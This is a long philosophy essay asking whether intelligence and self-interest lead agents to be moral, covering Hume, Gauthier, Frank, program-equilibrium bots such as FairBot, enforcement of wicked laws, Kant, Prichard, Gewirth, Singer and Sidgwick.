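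The economist Robert Frank gave the most promising reply in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that people are honest largely because of emotions such as guilt, which are hard to fake because they show in the face and voice through muscles that most of us can't control at will. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating therefore looks different from someone who has merely calculated that he should seem trustworthy. She passes up some safe opportunities to cheat, but people let her join ventures that require trust. Frank thought a few cheats could always succeed, because checking people's sincerity takes effort and people stop bothering when cheats are rare.

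If Frank is right, a self-interested person has a reason to want a conscience, but like Hume's knave, he can't get one just by seeing its advantages. An intelligent adult can choose honest friends and practise honest habits, and hope to develop one. A child whose parents taught her to feel guilty has the same advantage without having worked anything out. Gauthier, whom Uzan-Milofsky quotes, likewise described a truly just person as someone whose feelings move her to do an act because it is just.

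### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be transparent in a way that people can't. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player hands in a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players hand it in, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points in the card game. If only one player hands it in, the other gets at most 1, because the texts differ and the program defects. So neither player gains by switching to a different program, even though they play only once and nobody punishes anyone afterwards. The idea has forerunners in papers by McAfee from 1984 and Howard from 1988, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022)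 cites.

The rule is brittle, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

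Two copies of FairBot will cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This isn't obvious, since each might seem to have to wait for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the proof.

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's own rule, so the proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
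3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself.
4. So P is provable. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate too, so no program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The proof above puts no limit on how long the programs may search for proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with limited resources.

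FairBot meets Gauthier's condition because q is zero and two copies always recognise each other. It also has no later point at which to choose differently once the other side has done its part, because its disposition and its act are the same piece of text. The tenant has no such text to show the baker, and he has a year to reconsider.

Even under perfect transparency, a program that cooperates with everyone can be exploited. FairBot cooperates with such a program, although it could score 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and his colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators. A purely self-interested player who expected to meet some unconditional cooperators would have reason to prefer PrudentBot to FairBot.

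### How often you are wrong

People may have a selfish reason to stop looking for chances to cheat, because they misjudge which chances are safe. Frank thought that nearly everyone who is honest only when it seems to pay eventually gets caught. Unlike Gauthier's argument, this one works even if nobody can tell what sort of person you are.

Suppose breaking a rule gains you 10 when it really is safe and costs you 200 when you have misjudged it. Let e be the share of the cases you judge safe in which you are wrong. Breaking the rule in those cases pays on average if

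(1 − e) × 10 > e × 200

which means that e must be below 10/210, or about 4.8%.

| Wrong in this share of cases judged safe | Average result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 20% | −32 |
| 10% | −11 |
| 5% | −0.5 |
| 1% | +7.9 |
| 0.1% | +9.8 |

Suppose two people have the same values and face the same penalties, but one misjudges 10% of the time and the other 1%. When an exception looks safe, the first should keep the rule and the second should break it. If the first became as good a judge as the second, she would lose this reason to be honest.

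The argument is stronger than it looks for people of ordinary ability, because safe chances to cheat may be rare. Suppose only one chance in twenty is safe, and a bookkeeper can tell safe from unsafe 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 chances, she will recognise about 48 of the 50 safe ones, but she will also mistake about 48 of the 950 unsafe ones for safe. So about half the chances she judges safe are unsafe, for the same reason that most people who test positive for a rare disease are healthy. To get that share below 4.8%, she would have to judge about 99.7% of all chances correctly.

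She also has to know how good her judgement is. If she thinks her error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, she should expect to lose about 1.6 on each exception, so she should keep the rule. A short clean record is only weak evidence that the rate is 1%, since a person who is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 35% chance of getting away with ten exceptions in a row.

Higher stakes, like a heavier legal penalty, can give someone whose judgement has improved a reason to keep the rule again. If a mistake loses her 1,000 instead of 200, even the person with the 1% error rate has just enough reason to keep it, until her judgement improves further.

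## Does keeping enforced rules amount to being moral?

The bookkeeper would have no safe chances to cheat if her employer discovered every false entry. Similarly, if people always punished breaches of the rules they enforce, and the penalty always exceeded the gain, every prudent agent would keep those rules. But intelligence would hardly matter, because a dull agent would keep them as reliably as a clever one once both had seen what happened to offenders. And the rules people happen to enforce may not be the rules of morality.

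### Victims who can't hit back

Hume's *Enquiry* ends with the sensible knave. In an earlier section, *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He concludes that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They would own nothing, because they would have to hand over anything we wanted.

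Hume thinks the rules of justice don't bind the strong in their dealings with creatures too weak to cause them trouble. People adopt property rules because they are useful, and the rules don't bind where they have no use. After a shipwreck, he says, a survivor may grab whatever will save him without asking who owns it. Similarly, the strong gain nothing by respecting the property of these weaker creatures. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures are rational enough to obey orders and to resent their position, so they are excluded from justice only because they are weak.

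Hume thought humans really were in this position with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" the same about them, and that Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity. The word "imagine" suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong, but on his theory their mistake was to overestimate the difference in power, so a sufficiently well-armed colonist would have made no mistake. Hume also says that men in many nations have reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women can usually charm some men into changing sides. This makes women's rights depend on having allies among the strong. Some writers on AI fear that humans could one day be the weak creatures in Hume's example.

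David Gauthier accepted in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. His constrained maximizers restrain themselves only towards those whose cooperation they want. His rule against bargainers improving their position beforehand at each other's expense also protects only possible partners.

The political philosopher Brian Barry called theories of this kind "justice as mutual advantage" in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He objected that they stop requiring justice when one side is far more powerful than the other, which is when people usually think justice matters most. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that social contract theories deal badly with disability, justice between nations, and animals. In her view, these theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are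 for. Adults can make rules for the benefit of a baby who can't negotiate.

Contractarians have several replies. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, notes that for modern contractarians such as Gauthier the agreement is purely hypothetical. A patient in a coma can't consent, but nobody else has actually consented either. This answers the complaint that some people can't consent, but it doesn't explain why self-interested bargainers, even hypothetical ones, would give anything to someone who has nothing to offer.

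Anyone may have a stroke tomorrow, so prudent bargainers want rules that protect stroke patients, as a form of insurance. But no bargainer risks having been born with a disability or becoming an animal. If the bargainers didn't know who they were, as in John Rawls's version of the contract, they would have to consider more of these cases. But then they wouldn't be bargaining from their actual interests, and a selfish man who knows he is healthy could ask why he should be bound by what he would have agreed to in ignorance.

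Love gives them another reason, since parents will insist on protection for a disabled child, but an orphan with the same disability has to hope that a stranger will insist. In his University of Maryland lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers starts from the thought that a self-interested contract seems to give standing only to rational agents. He has argued elsewhere that the contract should still cover all humans, partly because officials could abuse any line drawn between rational humans and the rest. That is a good prudential argument, but it doesn't extend the contract to animals.

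Hume's own reply is that morality includes kindness to the weak as well as justice. This may be enough for the weak who live among people like Hume. But the agent in the enforcement argument acts only from self-interest, so he has no kindness for the weak to rely on.

### Wicked rules

People can also enforce rules that no one should keep. In 1850, the US Congress passed a Fugitive Slave Act that required people in free states to help return those who had escaped from slavery. Marshals could order bystanders to join a pursuit. Anyone who hid a fugitive faced a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, and $1,000 in damages for each person who got away. The commissioner who decided a case received $10 if he sent the prisoner back and $5 if he didn't, and the prisoner wasn't allowed to testify.

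Suppose a couple who had escaped slavery asked a farmer in Ohio to hide them. If he did and they got away, he could owe $3,000, about ten years' pay for a labourer earning a dollar a day, and go to prison as well. If punishment were certain, a prudent farmer would turn them away, and would join the search for them if a marshal asked. In practice, enforcement was patchy, and many people broke the law. More inspections made the dishonest trader in the earlier example honest, but better enforcement of this law would have sent more people back to slavery.

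The Act was not a moral rule, so a defender of the enforcement argument can say that the argument doesn't apply to it. But the farmer is responding to the fine, which is $1,000 whether the law is just or not. To conclude that a prudent agent is moral, the defender must assume that people enforce moral rules and never enforce wicked ones more heavily.

People who enforce a bad law sometimes face informal sanctions. Edward Loring, the Boston commissioner who sent Anthony Burns back to slavery in 1854, lost his lectureship at Harvard and later his post as a state judge. President Buchanan then made him a federal judge. A purely self-interested commissioner would have had to guess which side could do more for his career. In a town that approved of the Fugitive Slave Act, he would have had no self-interested reason to refuse to enforce it.

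Another possible defence is that people have a moral reason to obey even bad laws. In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his 1795 essay on peace, Kant writes that unjust public law must stand until people can reform it peacefully, because even a poor legal order is better than none. This might be a reason not to overthrow the government, but it is a much weaker reason to join a slave hunt. In any case, the prudent farmer has a different reason for obeying.

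### Duties that nobody enforces

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to prevent it. By this principle, you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though your clothes will get muddy. Singer thinks distance makes no moral difference, so you have the same duty to a starving child on another continent.

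Sanctions are much weaker at a distance. If you watch a child drown, your neighbours may never speak to you again. If you don't send £50 abroad, nobody will know which child it would have helped, and her parents can't reproach you. A prudent person might still give money away to improve her reputation, but a bench with her name on it would do more for that than an anonymous gift to famine relief.

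Hume expected justice to spread as people had more to do with each other. When several families form a society, their rules apply throughout it but "lose their force when carried one step farther". When societies start to trade, the boundaries of justice widen. Trade gives an exporter a reason to deal fairly with customers overseas. But the people who most need help, such as those who are starving, have little to offer in return.

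If aid to strangers is generous but optional, as some people think, a selfish person who gives nothing breaks no moral rule. That is a serious position about aid, but it fails as a general defence of the enforcement argument. The defender would have to treat every unenforced duty as optional, including the duty to keep a promise that only a dying friend heard. The argument would then be true by definition, because only enforced rules would count as moral.

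A government can turn an unenforced duty into an enforced one, for instance by taxing people to pay for foreign aid. It can also protect victims who can't retaliate. In 1822, the British Parliament made it an offence to beat cattle cruelly, which gave selfish drovers a reason to hold back. But Parliament had nothing to fear from the cattle, so someone had to care about the animals before anybody had a prudent reason to treat them well.

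### The shopkeeper and the devils

Suppose people enforce all the right rules and no wrong ones. An agent who keeps them only to avoid punishment behaves perfectly, but it is still doubtful whether she is moral.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers. He charges everyone the same price, even a child, because it is good for business. The University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty* explains that, for Kant, such an act accords with duty but doesn't express a good will.

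*Kants Groundwork* contrasts this businessman with a shopkeeper who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, the reluctant shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth and the businessman's doesn't. Velleman is puzzled that doing your duty should have a special value when you don't want to do it. Many people would rather buy from someone who likes her customers and has never thought of cheating them.

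But one can reject Kant's view of the reluctant shopkeeper and still agree with him about the businessman. Hume says in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?* that when we praise an action, we consider only the motive behind it. Cruise (2024), in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*, gives the example of someone who saves a drowning person only in the hope of a reward, and so earns no praise. Unlike Kant, Hume denies that a sense of duty can first make an act virtuous. If you do something because it is virtuous, it must already be virtuous for some other reason. But neither philosopher gives the shopkeeper moral credit for wanting more trade.

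Kant still thought self-interest could achieve a great deal. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to the same essay, he argues that even a race of devils could solve the problem of organizing a state, "if only they are intelligent". He is replying to the claim that only a nation of angels could sustain a republic. Each devil needs general laws to survive but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. The task is to design a constitution under which their selfish aims check each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims.

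This is close to the enforcement argument, and Kant accepts most of it. Intelligence matters because the devils must see that they need laws and work out how to restrain each other. But he says such a system makes a man a good citizen, "even if not a morally good person", and he claims only that it works for public conduct. A devil could still lie to his friends. And if some of the devils were too weak to cause trouble, the others would have no selfish reason to protect them by law.

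### Prichard's objection

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought the attempt to justify morality by self-interest was misguided. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he describes someone who notices how much he gives up to meet his obligations and asks why he should meet them. Suppose he has promised to sell his horse for £50 and another buyer then offers £80. If a friend convinces him that breaking his promise would lose him £100 of business, he will want to keep it. But he has learned only that keeping it pays, and he asked whether he ought to. Prichard says such an answer "only makes us want to" keep our engagements.

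Prichard himself thinks we recognize obligations directly, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may need to learn more facts first, for example that a story will hurt someone listening. Once we know them, no further proof is possible or necessary.

He judged the act itself less strictly than Kant did. If we pay our bills from fear of the county court, he writes, we have done what we ought, though not as we ought. So he could accept that prudent people reliably do what is right, as long as people enforce the right rules. But he would deny that the court's threat makes paying right.

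In *Duty and Interest*, reprinted in his *Moral Writings*, Prichard (2002) adds that anyone who insists on a necessary connection between duty and advantage is committed to saying that our only duty is to do what benefits us. That seems too strong, since the two could always coincide without either explaining the other. But if they merely coincide, an act's advantage still doesn't explain why it is a duty.

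*Prichard vs. Plato* defends the ancient philosophers against Prichard. He assumes that duty and interest are entirely distinct and that we already know clearly what each involves, but Plato accepts neither assumption. If a just soul is part of a person's good, showing someone that justice is good for him may also teach him something about justice. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help the enforcement argument, because a fine or a lost customer is bad for a person in the ordinary sense that Prichard had in mind.

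A defender can also say that the enforcement argument is meant for different people than Prichard's. The man with the horse already half believes that he ought to keep his promise, and he wants reassurance. Hearing that the obligation is self-evident won't move someone who doesn't care what he ought to do, but the prospect of losing £100 may.

### Reliable motives and borrowed ones

Customers may care more about whether the shopkeeper's motive is reliable than whether it is pure. A child who gets the right change is no worse off if the shopkeeper was honest for the sake of business. A sense of duty can also be weak, and a customer might reasonably prefer a greedy shopkeeper with a reputation to protect over a conscientious one who regularly gives in to temptation.

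This is a good reply wherever enforcement is certain. Elsewhere, reliability is a reason to care about motives, because they help us predict what someone will do when circumstances change. If the shopkeeper moves to a railway station, where he never sees the same customer twice, he loses his old reason to be honest. Kant remarks in the appendix that practice often refutes the saying "Honesty is the best policy", and where the saying is false, we can't rely on a shopkeeper who is honest only because he believes it.

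Another reply is that a good motive can grow out of a prudent one, and Kant gives this some support. He thinks most people believe they would respect the law if they could count on others to do so, and a government partly gives them that assurance. By restraining violence, it makes it easier to develop a direct respect for what is right. He calls this a great step towards morality, "though not yet a moral step".

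In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume separates how people set up rules of justice from why they come to think it morally good to keep them. According to Collison's *Parents, Politicians, and the Public* (2016), people first adopt the rules to secure property for themselves and their families. Sympathy, the tendency to pick up other people's feelings, then makes them dislike injustice to others as well, and upbringing turns this dislike into settled attitudes. Adam Smith objected that everybody hates fraud, though few people have ever thought about its effect on society. Collison replies that Hume's account doesn't require people to think about this effect, because sympathy and upbringing work without such reflection.

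If this is right, real morality can begin with prudence. But it develops mostly through sympathy and a good upbringing, neither of which is a form of intelligence.

Sanctions can also weaken a moral motive that people already have. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six centres started fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have stopped feeling that they were imposing on the teachers and started feeling that they were paying for a service. The fine was small, and a large one might well have made everyone punctual, but probably only while it lasted.

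People can also become sincere about wicked rules in the same way as about good ones. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn grows up where slavery is legal, and he feels guilty about helping Jim escape because he thinks he is stealing from Jim's owner. He writes her a letter saying where Jim is. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him and tears up the letter, although he expects to go to hell for it.

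## Does reason itself give a motive to be moral?

Huckleberry Finn reasoned that he ought to send the letter, but his affection for Jim stopped him. Some philosophers would say he reasoned badly. On their view, if he had thought harder, he would have seen that nobody can rightfully own a man, and seeing this would have moved him to help Jim even if he had disliked Jim and faced certain punishment. If reason works like that, intelligence could make people moral without courts, reputations or victims who retaliate.

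### Nobody does wrong knowingly

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates rejects the common view that anger, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave. People often seem to know what is best and do something else, and they say that pleasure overcame them. Socrates argues that this explanation makes no sense.

1. People call a pleasure bad only because it leads to pain or costs them greater pleasures. They call a painful treatment good only because it leads to pleasure or prevents worse pain.
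2. So they have no standard of good and bad except pleasure and pain.
3. "He did something bad because pleasure overcame him" therefore means "He did something bad because something good overcame him", which is ridiculous.
4. What they must mean is that he accepted a larger evil to get a smaller good.
5. Nobody would do that if he saw how large each one was. So he misjudged them, much as people misjudge the size of distant objects.

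Suppose a man would get 10 units of pleasure from drinking tonight and suffer 15 units of pain tomorrow. If tomorrow's pain looks half its real size from tonight, he counts it as 7.5 and drinks. Socrates thinks the man needs an art of measurement, which would correct for distance in time and show him the full 15. He concludes that people are ignorant when they are said to be overcome by pleasure, and that nobody willingly pursues what he thinks is bad. Socrates extends this to courage, arguing that cowards run away because they don't know what is really dangerous. Protagoras agrees more and more reluctantly and finally stops answering.

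Socrates' argument implies that a teacher could make people good by improving their judgement, but it supports prudence at most, because the pleasures and pains in it seem to be the agent's own. An embezzler who measured pleasures and pains perfectly would drink less, but he would stop embezzling only if it was bad for him. Plato needed the *Republic*'s account of the just soul to argue that it was.

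Aristotle doubted even the part about prudence. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since people do act against their own judgement, a failing that philosophers call weakness of will. Aristotle explains that a man can have knowledge without using it. A drunk geometer still knows geometry, and a man overcome by appetite may recite the right principle as a drunk recites poetry. Aristotle partly agrees with Socrates here, because the man keeps his general knowledge but loses sight of a particular fact, such as that this glass is one too many.

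Elsewhere in the *Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, from practical wisdom, which also requires good character. He considers cleverness admirable if the goal is good and villainous if it isn't. He also thinks a clever person can be weak-willed, but a practically wise person can't.

### Kant and the false promise

Kant bases his argument on what a rational agent can consistently will, not on pleasure. He thinks rational agents act on principles, which he calls maxims. In the *Groundwork*, he describes a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. Kant's test is whether the man can will that everyone act on his maxim. If everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the lie wouldn't get him a loan. So he can't consistently will both his own lie and a world in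 which everyone lies as he does.

A selfish man will ask why he should care about this test. Kant answers that a rational agent has to think of himself as free when he deliberates, able to choose for reasons instead of being driven by his desires. If he is free in this sense, his most basic principle can't depend on what he happens to want. It can require only that his maxims be fit to serve as laws for every rational agent. Kant concludes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing.

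Critics often accept that reasons are general but deny that this shows reason requires us to be moral. If the borrower's need is a reason for him to lie to you, then your need would be a reason for you to lie to him. He can admit this and ask for security before he lends you anything. Like Hume's knave, he wants to lie while other people stay honest. Kant himself says that wrongdoers want the law to hold in general but make an exception for themselves. He thought this revealed a contradiction in the wrongdoer's will, but it may only show that the wrongdoer is selfish.

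Kant also admits near the end of the *Groundwork* that human reason can't explain how pure reason moves anyone to act. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he treats our awareness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no proof. This offers little to persuade someone who reports no such awareness.

### Gewirth's derivation

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to start from a fact that even a selfish person can't deny, that he acts for purposes. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is made from the agent's own point of view and goes roughly as follows.

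1. I act for some purpose, which I regard as good enough to pursue.
2. I can't act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.
7. So I ought not to interfere with other people's freedom and well-being.

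Gewirth thought that anyone who rejected the conclusion would contradict himself. Steps 5 and 6 are stronger than they look. An agent who says he has the right only because he is unusually clever must accept that he would have no right if he were less clever, even though he would need freedom and well-being just as much.

Most of the dispute concerns step 4. Gewirth defends it by saying that if I deny that others ought to leave me alone, I accept that they may interfere and leave me without what I have just said I must have. But suppose two people dying of thirst find one bottle of water, which each needs to live. Each can see that the other has just as good a reason to grab it, and neither has to think that the other ought to hold back. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is very different from having a right to it, because rights depend on socially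 established rules. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can decline to make rules for other people at all, and can want them to keep out of his way and fight them if they don't.

A defender can reply that step 4 claims only a prudential right, based on the agent's own needs. That makes step 4 easier to accept but weakens the steps after it. If my right rests on my needs, consistency requires me to admit that your right rests on your needs. But it doesn't follow that your needs give *me* a reason to do anything.

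### Singer's escalator

Peter Singer makes a weaker claim in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who starts may go further than he meant to. He illustrates this with a story about Thomas Hobbes, who saw a theorem in an open copy of Euclid and swore it was impossible. Hobbes read the proof, then the earlier proofs it relied on, and was convinced.

People begin to reason about ethics when they have to defend their conduct to the rest of their group. A hunter who says "I should get more meat because I want it" won't persuade anybody. He needs a reason that others could accept, such as that whoever kills the animal should get more of it. When somebody else kills the animal, the same rule gives the hunter less. Once people are used to such reasons, one of them may ask why the rules protect only their own tribe, since from a neutral standpoint favoring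 one's own group is no more justified than favoring oneself. Singer thinks that this reasoning eventually leads to giving equal weight to the similar interests of all creatures.

Unlike Glaucon's bargain, such a morality would protect an infant or a cow. Something like this has plausibly happened, since many people have come to oppose practices their own group profited from, such as slavery.

But the hunter can stop short of acting impartially. He may use impartial language because it persuades other people, and if he is clever, he will be good at finding an impartial-sounding rule that gives him the meat. Even if he sincerely agrees that his interests are no more important than anyone else's from a neutral standpoint, he can ask why he should act from that standpoint. Singer himself accepted in *Practical Ethics* (1979) that no answer to the question "Why act morally?" gives everyone an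 overwhelming reason to do so, and that unethical conduct isn't always irrational. The escalator may describe how reasoning tends to affect people who already want to justify themselves to others. Psychologists can check whether people who reason about ethics for a living behave any more morally.

### Hume on reason and desire

Socrates denied that knowledge is a slave, but Hume wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason is, and ought to be, "the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and feelings of every kind, including calm ones such as kindness.

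His argument starts from the claim that reason discovers truths, either about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or about matters of fact, such as what causes what. Neither kind of truth motivates anyone who doesn't care about it. If you learn that a bridge is unsafe, you will stay off it only if you would rather not fall. Desires don't represent the world as being any particular way, so they can't be false, and reason can't show them to be mistaken. It can only correct the beliefs that go with them, such as the belief that an empty bottle has a drink in it, or that a bad method will get you what you want.

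Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He said the same of accepting total ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort, and of preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good. If Hume is right, reason requires neither prudence nor kindness, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee the prudence that the enforcement argument assumes.

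Thomas Nagel turned this point against Hume in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If you will be living in Italy next year and will want to speak Italian then, you have a reason to start learning now, even if you feel no desire to learn it today. Seeing that you will have a reason later seems enough to move you. Nagel argued that other people's reasons can move us in a similar way. If you can act for the sake of your future self without a special desire to help it, you may be able to act for the sake of another person without one too. A follower of Hume can answer that you do have a relevant desire now, a standing concern for your own future. Most people have that concern, and far fewer have an equally strong one for strangers, which would explain why prudence seems much more obviously rational than altruism.

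Williams developed Hume's view in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach a motive to do it by sound deliberation from the motives he already has. Those motives include his projects and loyalties as well as his desires, and deliberation can change them a good deal by revealing false beliefs or helping him imagine vividly what an act would be like. Williams takes an example from Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because his ancestors were all soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of clear thinking would lead him from what he cares about to a motive to enlist, on Williams's view the family is wrong to tell him he has a reason to enlist.

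The same goes for a man who is cruel to his wife and would not stop however soundly he deliberated. Williams would let us call him brutal and selfish, but not say that he has a reason to be kinder. Christine Korsgaard replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that this conclusion depends on what counts as sound deliberation. If Kant is right that deliberating soundly includes testing one's maxims, the cruel man can reach a motive to be kind, whatever he cares about now. Williams's account rules this out only if we already know that Kant is wrong.

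### The coherent villain

A villain who reasons without error would be a problem for Kant and Gewirth. Allan Gibbard imagined one in a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard. His Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer as much as possible. He is fully informed, his aims are consistent, and he plans well. He also accepts what follows from his aims, including that another person with the same aims would have reason to torture him. If such a man is possible, more intelligence would make him better at torture without making him more moral.

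Derek Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational however coherent they are. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will be just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this man plainly has a reason to avoid the agony, even though he doesn't care about it. If so, Caligula may likewise have a reason not to cause other people agony, even if he doesn't care about their pain.

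In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street answers that we find the man irrational because we picture him as someone like us, who will scream on Tuesday and regret his choice. If we imagine in detail a person whose attitudes are coherent, he seems very strange, like a visitor from another species, but we can no longer say what mistake he is making. Street takes the same view of Caligula. She holds that a person's reasons depend on what he values, so Caligula may have no reason to stop, though we still have excellent reasons to stop him.

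Kantians can say that the example assumes what it is meant to prove, since they think Caligula is incoherent. That is fair, but they then have to identify two things he believes or wills that are inconsistent, and their attempts run into the difficulties above. Parfit instead holds that Caligula is consistent but is missing a truth about what there is reason to do. If being rational includes responding to such truths, then a fully rational person is moral. But neither the cleverness that cognitive tests measure nor skill in choosing means to one's ends obviously includes responding to them.

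### Sidgwick's tie

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, believed that reason can discover moral truths, but he couldn't show that a rational person must be moral. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found two principles that seemed self-evident. One requires us to aim at our own good over our whole life, and the other requires us to promote everyone's good, according to *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of a book about him.

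Suppose a woman has savings that could either make her old age comfortable or pay for operations to restore the sight of fifty strangers. She should keep the money according to the principle of prudence, but give it away according to the principle of benevolence. Sidgwick found no third principle that would rank the two, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. Hauskeller (2015) writes in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* that this dualism prevented Sidgwick from concluding that utilitarianism is the only rational answer to what we ought to do.

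Sidgwick thought he could argue with some egoists. If a man says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that other people's happiness must be equally good from that point of view. But if the man says only that *he* ought to pursue his own happiness, the reply doesn't apply, because he has made no claim about what is good from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick thought that because each of us is a separate person, it is reasonable to care about one's own life in a way that one doesn't care about other lives.

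The principles of self-interest and benevolence would never conflict if a just god rewarded benevolence. Legal punishment and damage to reputation already remove some of the conflicts. Where no reward or penalty does so, a more intelligent person would see both principles more clearly, but that would not help them choose between the two.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to decide between the two beliefs by asking where each comes from. They were responding to Street, who argues that evolution shaped our values to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched any independent moral truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this undermines many moral beliefs, but not the principle of universal benevolence. Concern for distant strangers didn't help anyone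 pass on their genes, so evolution is unlikely to have produced the belief directly. They think we grasp it by reason, which evolved because it was useful in general but also lets us see truths that don't help us survive, such as those of advanced mathematics. Egoism, by contrast, looks like the sort of belief that evolution would favour whether or not it was true, and if we discount it for that reason, only benevolence is left.

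Roger Crisp makes the most direct reply in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, arguing that the egoist principle is neither more nor less open to this kind of debunking than the principle of benevolence (Crisp 2016). Crisp (2025) develops the point, observing that evolution favours people who care about themselves and their relatives. A pure egoist, who would let his children starve if it suited him, is as far from that pattern as a pure utilitarian. A belief can also be both useful and true, since arithmetic helped our ancestors survive and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason.

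De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point out that thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions all reached something like universal benevolence. Crisp replies that most of them taught something much less impartial, and that the same traditions commonly allow or even require some self-love. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking too.

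Crisp has since moved towards their conclusion for reasons of his own. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings throw away value for no reason and another where they give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. The first group seems to him more open to a charge of irrationality. He also thinks that egoism depends on there being a self that lasts through time, which he has come to doubt, whereas suffering would still be bad in a world that contained only passing experiences. This is a better argument than the evolutionary one, but it shows mainly that unselfishness is rational, which a selfish person could accept without conceding that selfishness is irrational. Crisp recommends suspending judgement, because philosophers who are equally well placed to know still disagree.

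### Internalists and externalists

Even if reason did favour morality, and every sufficiently intelligent person could see what was right, they would still have to act on it. Moral internalists think that judging an act to be right gives a person some motive to do it. Externalists think that the person also needs a separate desire, such as a wish to do what is right, and could lack it.

Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose a good person plans to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the other. Her motivation reliably changes along with her opinion. An internalist can explain this easily. An externalist has to say that she wants to do whatever is right, simply because it is right, and changes her vote to satisfy that desire. Smith thinks this makes her sound as if she has a fetish for morality, because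 good people care directly about things like justice and their children's welfare. Externalists reply that wanting to do the right thing isn't odd, particularly when you aren't sure what it is.

Their main evidence is the amoralist, a person who is not moved by moral claims. Dung suggests psychopaths may be real examples. The evidence is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic inmates had trouble telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention, which might mean they don't fully understand morality. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told inmates in advance how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, and found that those with higher overall psychopathy scores identified them about as well as the rest.

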